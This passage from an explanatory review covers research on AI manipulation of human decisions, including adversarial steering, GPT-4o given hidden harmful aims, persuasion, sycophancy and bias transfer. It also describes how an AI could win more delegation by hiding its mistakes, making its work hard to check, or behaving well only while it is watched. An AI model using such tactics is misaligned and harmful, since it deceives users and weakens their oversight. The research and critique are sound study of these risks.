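| Imitation | Delegation spreads within teams | Tell a random group how much their colleagues delegate |
| Cautious users leaving | Experienced groups delegate more, but individuals don't change | Follow everyone from their first session |
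| Bias | People delegate more or check less without good reason, and get worse results for it | Plant harmless errors and measure results and effort |

*Long-term Measurements* (2026) compares ways of studying people's use of AI over time. Randomised trials let researchers control which model people use, but participants must keep coming back, and some drop out. Field studies can follow changes across a whole population but can't establish their causes. An AI company could combine the two by running a trial inside its own product. For example, it could give a random group of new users the same model and settings for six months and plant a few harmless errors each month. If those users caught fewer errors over time, a change in the model or settings could not be the reason. To judge whether any drop in checking was a mistake, the company would also need to record what each task was for and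 how much time users saved.

Anthropic's change of default offers a quicker test. The company could compare customers on the affected plans with those on other plans before and after 14 August, and record how many went back to approving actions themselves. The behaviour of those who didn't would be harder to interpret, since some would prefer automatic approval and others would have kept it only because it was the default.

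## How an AI system could exploit these weaknesses

A company that makes automatic approval the default may only want to save its customers time. But a company could also exploit people's limits on purpose, and an AI system could come to exploit them without anyone planning it.

A pension provider, for example, could tell its chatbot to steer customers towards the funds with the highest charges. A well-meaning provider could train its chatbot on customers' ratings, which might teach it to flatter them. The chatbot could also develop a goal that nobody gave it, such as keeping control of as many accounts as possible, and mislead customers to achieve it. In the main experiments on steering, the researchers gave the AI its goal, so the results are direct evidence about manipulation that a company intends, but only indirect evidence about an AI with a goal of its own.

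### A machine that learns how people choose

*Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making* (Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan, 2020) was an early demonstration that a machine can learn from data how to steer people. The researchers first recorded people doing a simple task under ordinary conditions. They then trained a neural network on these records to predict a person's next choice from their earlier choices and rewards, so that it could stand in for a real person.

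The researchers then trained a second AI system, the adversary, against this simulated person. The adversary controlled what the simulated person saw or earned, and it was rewarded whenever the simulated person did what the researchers wanted. Training took hundreds of thousands of steps, far too many to run with real people. The researchers then tested the trained adversary on new human participants. In two of the three tasks, the network that had simulated a person also followed each participant's choices and passed the adversary a running summary of them.

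| Task | People who supplied training data | People steered | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose one of two squares | 484 | 157 | Chose the target square 70% of the time |
| Press a key for common shapes but not for rare ones | 770 | 139 | 11.7 errors on average, compared with 9.5 when the order was random |
| Invest with a partner that tries to earn the most | 232 | 209 | The partner earned more than one that repaid at random |
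| Invest with a partner that tries to equalise earnings | 232 | 155 | The two players' earnings were closer than with random repayment |

In the first task, people picked the left or the right square and saw whether it paid them a cent. The adversary had to place exactly 25 rewards on each square, so it couldn't reward only one of them. It placed rewards on the target square when the person was likely to choose it, and used up the other square's rewards when the person was likely to miss them.

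These people chose reasonably given what they could see. They saw only the result of the square they had chosen, and on that evidence the target square did look better. They may also have lost little, since sticking to one square throughout would have earned 25 cents whichever square it was. The adversary succeeded by controlling the evidence, which can mislead careful people too.

In the key-pressing task, the adversary could change only the order of the shapes, and it did not react to what each person did. It put more of the rare shapes near the end, when people were already making more mistakes. The increase of about two errors per person is small, but the adversary had little control over the task.

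The investment task had ten rounds. In each round, people received 20 units and chose how many to send to a partner, played by the adversary. The researchers tripled the amount sent, and the adversary decided how much to repay. The version trained to earn as much as possible repaid generously at first, cut its repayments once people trusted it, and repaid nothing in the last round. Nobody had programmed these tactics. The version trained to equalise earnings used the same method to produce a fairer result, so learning to steer people is not harmful in itself.

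These tasks were much simpler than most real decisions. The adversary in the first task had many rounds with each person and controlled every reward, whereas a pension provider may see one decision a year from each customer and can't control the stock market. Researchers have since applied a similar method in a more realistic setting. They modelled how people combine an AI's recommendation with its explanation, then altered the explanations to push people towards decisions the researchers had chosen. People often didn't notice anything wrong.

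### A chatbot with a hidden aim

Language models can steer people without being trained on data about the task. Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, asked 233 people to imagine three situations in which someone needed advice. For some people the situations were about purchases, such as a fitness tracker, and for others they were about emotional problems, such as a conflict with a close friend. Each situation had one good option and three harmful ones. For the tracker, the harmful options were a product that probably didn't exist, one that cost more than the budget and one with a subscription that became expensive later.

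Participants rated the options, discussed them with GPT-4o for at least ten turns and rated them again. Some talked to a version that the researchers had told to be neutral. Others talked to a version with a hidden aim, which received 100 points for steering the person to one particular harmful option, 50 for either of the other two harmful options and none for the good one. A third group talked to a version that had the same aim and a list of established psychological tactics, such as charm and guilt.

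| AI's instructions | Purchases: switched to a harmful option | Purchases: switched to the best option | Emotional problems: switched to a harmful option | Emotional problems: switched to the best option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 28.3%* | 31.7% | 12.8% | 28.2% |
| Hidden aim | 61.4%* | 5.3% | 42.3% | 11.7% |
| Hidden aim and tactics | 59.6% | 4.4% | 41.5% | 13.0% |

*The paper's abstract gives 35.8% and 62.3%.

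The list of tactics made little difference to which options people switched to. A dishonest pension provider might therefore be able to steer customers without expertise in psychology, just by instructing an AI system to favour certain funds.

The experiment probably made steering easier than it would be in a shop. The products had no brand names or outside reviews, and participants were choosing for an imaginary person with imaginary money, so they had little reason to hold a firm opinion or defend it. But people do ask chatbots about unfamiliar products, and someone who asks which fitness tracker to buy may also know only what the chatbot tells her about the options.

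### Personal targeting or plain information?

People who argue that AI will exploit human weaknesses often assume that it will tailor its approach to each person. In the experiment by Sabour and colleagues, every version of the AI had information about the participant's personality traits, so we can't tell from the results whether this information helped.

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, tested this on a much larger scale. In three experiments, 76,977 British adults talked to one of 19 language models, which tried to change their opinion on one of 707 political issues. The researchers measured opinions on a 100-point scale and compared them with the opinions of people whom no AI had tried to persuade.

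Giving a model information about the person, or training it on such information, added only 0.43 points to its effect on average. The information included the person's original opinion, their reasons for it and, in some versions, their age, gender and politics. No method of personalisation added more than one point. By contrast, telling a model to concentrate on facts and evidence raised its effect by 2.29 points, from about 8.3 with a plain instruction to be persuasive to about 10.6. Some techniques recommended by psychologists, such as appealing to the person's moral values, did worse than the plain instruction.

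The models persuaded people mainly by giving them a lot of information, much of it accurate. This seems to overwhelm people's capacity to check claims more than it exploits a bias. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that a model using the most persuasive combination of methods would move opinions by 15.9 points and make about 22 factual claims in a conversation, 30% of them inaccurate. A person would have to find those six or seven inaccurate claims in conversations that lasted nine minutes on average.

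The false claims did not seem to be why people were persuaded. When the researchers told one model to make things up, its claims became slightly less accurate but no more persuasive. Accuracy seems to fall as a side effect of making more claims, so a company that trains a chatbot only to be convincing could end up with a misleading one.

Small organisations could also do such training. The researchers trained a second model to predict which of at least 12 possible replies would change a person's mind most, and had a small, freely available language model use that reply each time. The small model's persuasive effect rose from about 6 points to 9, matching a version of GPT-4o from August 2024. Making models bigger helped less. Training a model with ten times as much computing power would add an estimated 1.6 points, although this estimate is based on models available by May 2025 and may not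 hold for newer ones.

### Training that rewards agreement

A chatbot can become sycophantic, agreeing with or flattering its users at the expense of accuracy, without anyone intending manipulation. Developers often ask people which of two answers they prefer, then train the model to produce more answers like the preferred one. If people even slightly prefer answers that agree with them, training on many of these comparisons pushes the model towards agreement.

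Sycophancy seems to be common. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) cites early tests in which larger models were more likely to repeat a user's preferred answer. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) describes an experiment on seven families of models in which a user simply said which answer they believed. When that answer was wrong, the models agreed with it 64% of the time on average.

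Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, studied personal advice, where there is often no right answer to check a model's response against. They collected 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had judged that all of these people were, but 11 leading models took the person's side in 51% of cases on average. The models also approved of 47% of a set of harmful actions, including pasting a former supervisor's signature onto a document.

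The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In two of them, participants read an AI's verdict on an imagined conflict. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their past with an AI that either took their side or disapproved of what they had done. Those whose AI took their side rated themselves about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale and were 10% less willing to apologise or make amends.

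They also rated this AI's answers about 9% higher, trusted it more and were 13% more willing to come back to it with similar questions. In another of the experiments, people trusted a verdict less if they thought it came from an AI rather than a human, but it influenced them just as much. Labelling advice as AI-generated may therefore do little to protect people from it.

One weakness of the study is that it compared the flattering AI with a critical one rather than a neutral one, so people may have been put off by criticism as much as they were attracted by flattery. Cheng and colleagues say they left out a neutral version because people often took neutral answers as approval.

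Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, compared a sycophantic AI with a neutral one. In an additional test with 1,099 people, one conversation with the sycophantic AI did not make them blame the other person more or consider that person's view less. Some of the harm that Cheng and colleagues found may therefore depend on the comparison with a critical AI. But when 500 people tried a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging AI without knowing which was which, 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one. They tended to say it understood them best, while those who chose the challenging AI tended to say it gave the most objective advice.

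These preferences give developers a reason to leave sycophancy in place. Sharma and colleagues also found that users rated potentially disempowering conversations more favourably than average. But neither set of experiments involved training a model on participants' ratings, so they show that the incentive exists but not how much of today's sycophancy it caused.

### When the AI's bias becomes the user's

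A biased AI can also change the judgements people make on their own. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (2024), Glickman and Sharot showed 50 people sets of 12 faces for half a second each and asked whether each set was on average more sad or more happy. Exactly half the sets were more sad, but people answered "sad" 53% of the time. The researchers trained an image-recognition AI on these answers, and it labelled sets "sad" 65% of the time.

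The AI exaggerated the bias because people's answers were inconsistent. When a pattern is hard to find, a model can improve its predictions by favouring the more common answer. In an extreme test, the researchers trained the AI on random labels, 53% of which were "sad", and it learned to call every set sad.

A new group of people then judged 300 sets, answering each time before they saw the AI's answer. Beforehand, they had said "sad" about 50% of the time. When they were shown the AI's answers, this rose from 51% in the first block of trials to 61% in the last. They can't simply have been copying the AI, because they answered first. People who saw other humans' answers showed no such change. When the researchers told people that the AI's answers came from a human, the bias still grew, but by less.

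In a task about estimating the movement of dots, by contrast, people who worked with an accurate algorithm became more accurate themselves. A biased algorithm influenced people just as strongly, but they thought the accurate one had influenced them more. Glickman and Sharot point out that learning from an AI can be rational for someone who believes it is better than they are.

This could make an AI's errors harder to catch. The gardener checks her tax return partly by asking whether the figures look right. If an AI puts too many of her expenses in one category for three years, the mistake may start to look normal to her. Her chance of catching an error, *d* in the delegation rule, would then fall even if she looked just as carefully. The experiment did not test this prediction, since it measured how people judged faces, not how well they caught an AI's errors.

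### From steering choices to taking them over

Most of these experiments measured whether an AI could change an opinion or a choice. There is less evidence that an AI can persuade people to hand over more decisions.

The closest evidence comes from the longest experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues, in which 1,364 Americans either had no AI or discussed personal matters with one every other day for three weeks. People usually prefer to ask friends and family for advice, but this preference was 0.37 points weaker on a seven-point scale among participants with a sycophantic AI than among those with a neutral one. By the end, participants with the sycophantic AI were nearly as inclined to ask it for advice as to ask their friends and family. They also intended more strongly to act on its advice. They were slightly less satisfied with their social lives but spent as much time with other people.

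These are small differences in what people said they would do. A person can also ask an AI for advice every day and still make all her own decisions. But if she asks the AI instead of her sister, she loses someone who might have told her that the AI's advice was bad.

Akbulut and colleagues found something similar in their five-day study. Afterwards, participants were more comfortable asking the chatbot for advice than asking friends, acquaintances or experts. In two of the three groups, people had also become less comfortable asking other humans. Every group used an AI, though, so spending five days thinking about difficult relationships might have caused this drop, rather than the chatbot.

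The delegation rule suggests more direct ways for an AI to get users to hand it decisions. It could understate its own error rate, exaggerate the user's or make the work sound harder than it is. In experiments by Dietvorst and colleagues, people lost confidence in an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes. A simpler method, then, would be for the AI to hide its mistakes, which might keep users' confidence without having to persuade them of anything.

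An AI could get people to stop checking its work without exploiting a bias. When the gardener's AI gets 5% of returns wrong, a check saves her £8 on average and takes £4 worth of effort. If the AI made its returns so long and complicated that checking took more than £8 worth of effort, she would be right to stop, but her expected cost would rise from £6 to £10 a return. Warning her about cognitive biases would not help, but a rule that returns must be short and clear might.

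A company could deliberately build an AI that exploits these weaknesses, or training could produce one by accident. If a developer rewarded an AI every time a user approved its work without changes, long and confusing work might score well because users gave up on correcting it. Researchers could test this by giving people an agent that makes a series of small purchases with real money. They could reward one version for the quality of its purchases and another for how often people let it buy without asking, then compare how much people delegated to each version, how often they checked its purchases, and whether they took back control when reminded that they could.

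Checking 150 of the AI's returns without finding an error should reassure the gardener only if the AI would behave the same way once she stopped checking. An AI with its own goal could, like the adversary in the investment task, behave well for only as long as this served that goal. In the early rounds of that task, the adversary would have been difficult to tell from a generous partner. A good record is therefore weak evidence of how a system will behave later if it can plan ahead and benefits from being trusted.

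In the experiments with hidden aims, the AI worked out its own tactics. Dezfouli and colleagues gave their adversary only a score to maximise, and GPT-4o steered people about as well without a list of tactics as with one. So an AI that had the goal of gaining control might not need anyone to teach it how to manipulate people. Neither experiment shows that AI systems develop such a goal, or that they would pursue it consistently over months while hiding it from their developers.

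### Memory, time and knowledge of the user

Future assistants may remember years of conversations, read their users' email and talk to them every day. Many people expect this to make the assistants far better at manipulation, but the evidence so far is mixed.

In a study by Akbulut and colleagues that lasted a few days, people whose AI remembered earlier conversations felt no closer to it than people whose AI did not. In the first session, people were less willing to follow advice from an AI instructed to personalise its answers, perhaps because the personalisation seemed presumptuous. But people revealed more about themselves with each session, and the amount rose fastest when the AI had a memory. Over a longer period, such an AI could collect much more personal information to use.

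Long contact with an AI may affect people's judgement even if the AI doesn't remember them. The AI in the three-week study kept no memory of earlier conversations, but people still felt increasingly understood by it, particularly if it was sycophantic. In the faces experiment, people's bias also grew with repeated exposure. But people's preference for friends' advice weakened early in the three weeks and then stayed weaker, so longer use wouldn't necessarily produce a proportionally larger effect.

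The results on modelling individuals seem to conflict. Hackenburg and colleagues found that knowing about a person hardly helped, while the adversary in the two-squares task relied on a model of how people respond. Its tactics also had to fit the decision-maker. An adversary trained against a standard learning program got that program to choose the target square 73% of the time, but got a simulated person to choose it only 58% of the time.

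The difference may come from the kind of information the AI has about a person. Age and politics reveal little about which argument will work on someone, but a record of how she responded to the last hundred offers may reveal a lot. Assistants that handle shopping or investments could build such records. No one has tested whether these records would make an AI much better at steering important decisions, or whether they would help it gain control of them. Most of the language models in these experiments are also out of date, and newer ones might manipulate people more skilfully or be more likely to refuse.

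### Would people notice?

People may learn to resist, as the students in the experiments by Jones and colleagues did when they found out the correct answers. Some participants in the experiment by Sabour and colleagues also became suspicious. Among those who discussed purchases, 29% of the people whose AI had a hidden aim and a list of tactics mentioned signs of a hidden motive without being asked, compared with 13% of those whose AI had only the hidden aim.

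People were less likely to suspect a hidden motive when the subject was emotional. Fewer than 10% of those who discussed emotional problems with a manipulative AI mentioned one, and more than three quarters found the AI helpful. A buyer will discover within a week that a fitness tracker is useless, but someone whose chatbot encouraged her to avoid a friend may never learn how an honest conversation would have gone.

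Rival companies and journalists could expose manipulation that individuals miss. If a pension provider's chatbot favoured expensive funds, a competitor could ask it the same question a thousand times and publish the results. Such tests would work less well if the chatbot treated each customer differently or manipulated them over months. They would also do little about sycophancy, because competition for users may reward it. But 45% of people in the test with three AIs did not choose the sycophantic one, so there may be a market for a more honest AI.

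The effects may also be smaller outside experiments. Researchers paid people to take part, and Hackenburg and colleagues doubt that many would choose to have long, detailed political discussions with an AI in ordinary life. In one of their experiments, more than half of the change in opinion had disappeared after a month, though the 36% to 42% that remained is a lasting effect for such a short conversation.

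The fading of a persuasive effect matters less when a person acts before it wears off. If a chatbot persuades the pension employee to give an agent access to her account, her enthusiasm may be gone a month later, but the agent will still have access until she removes it.
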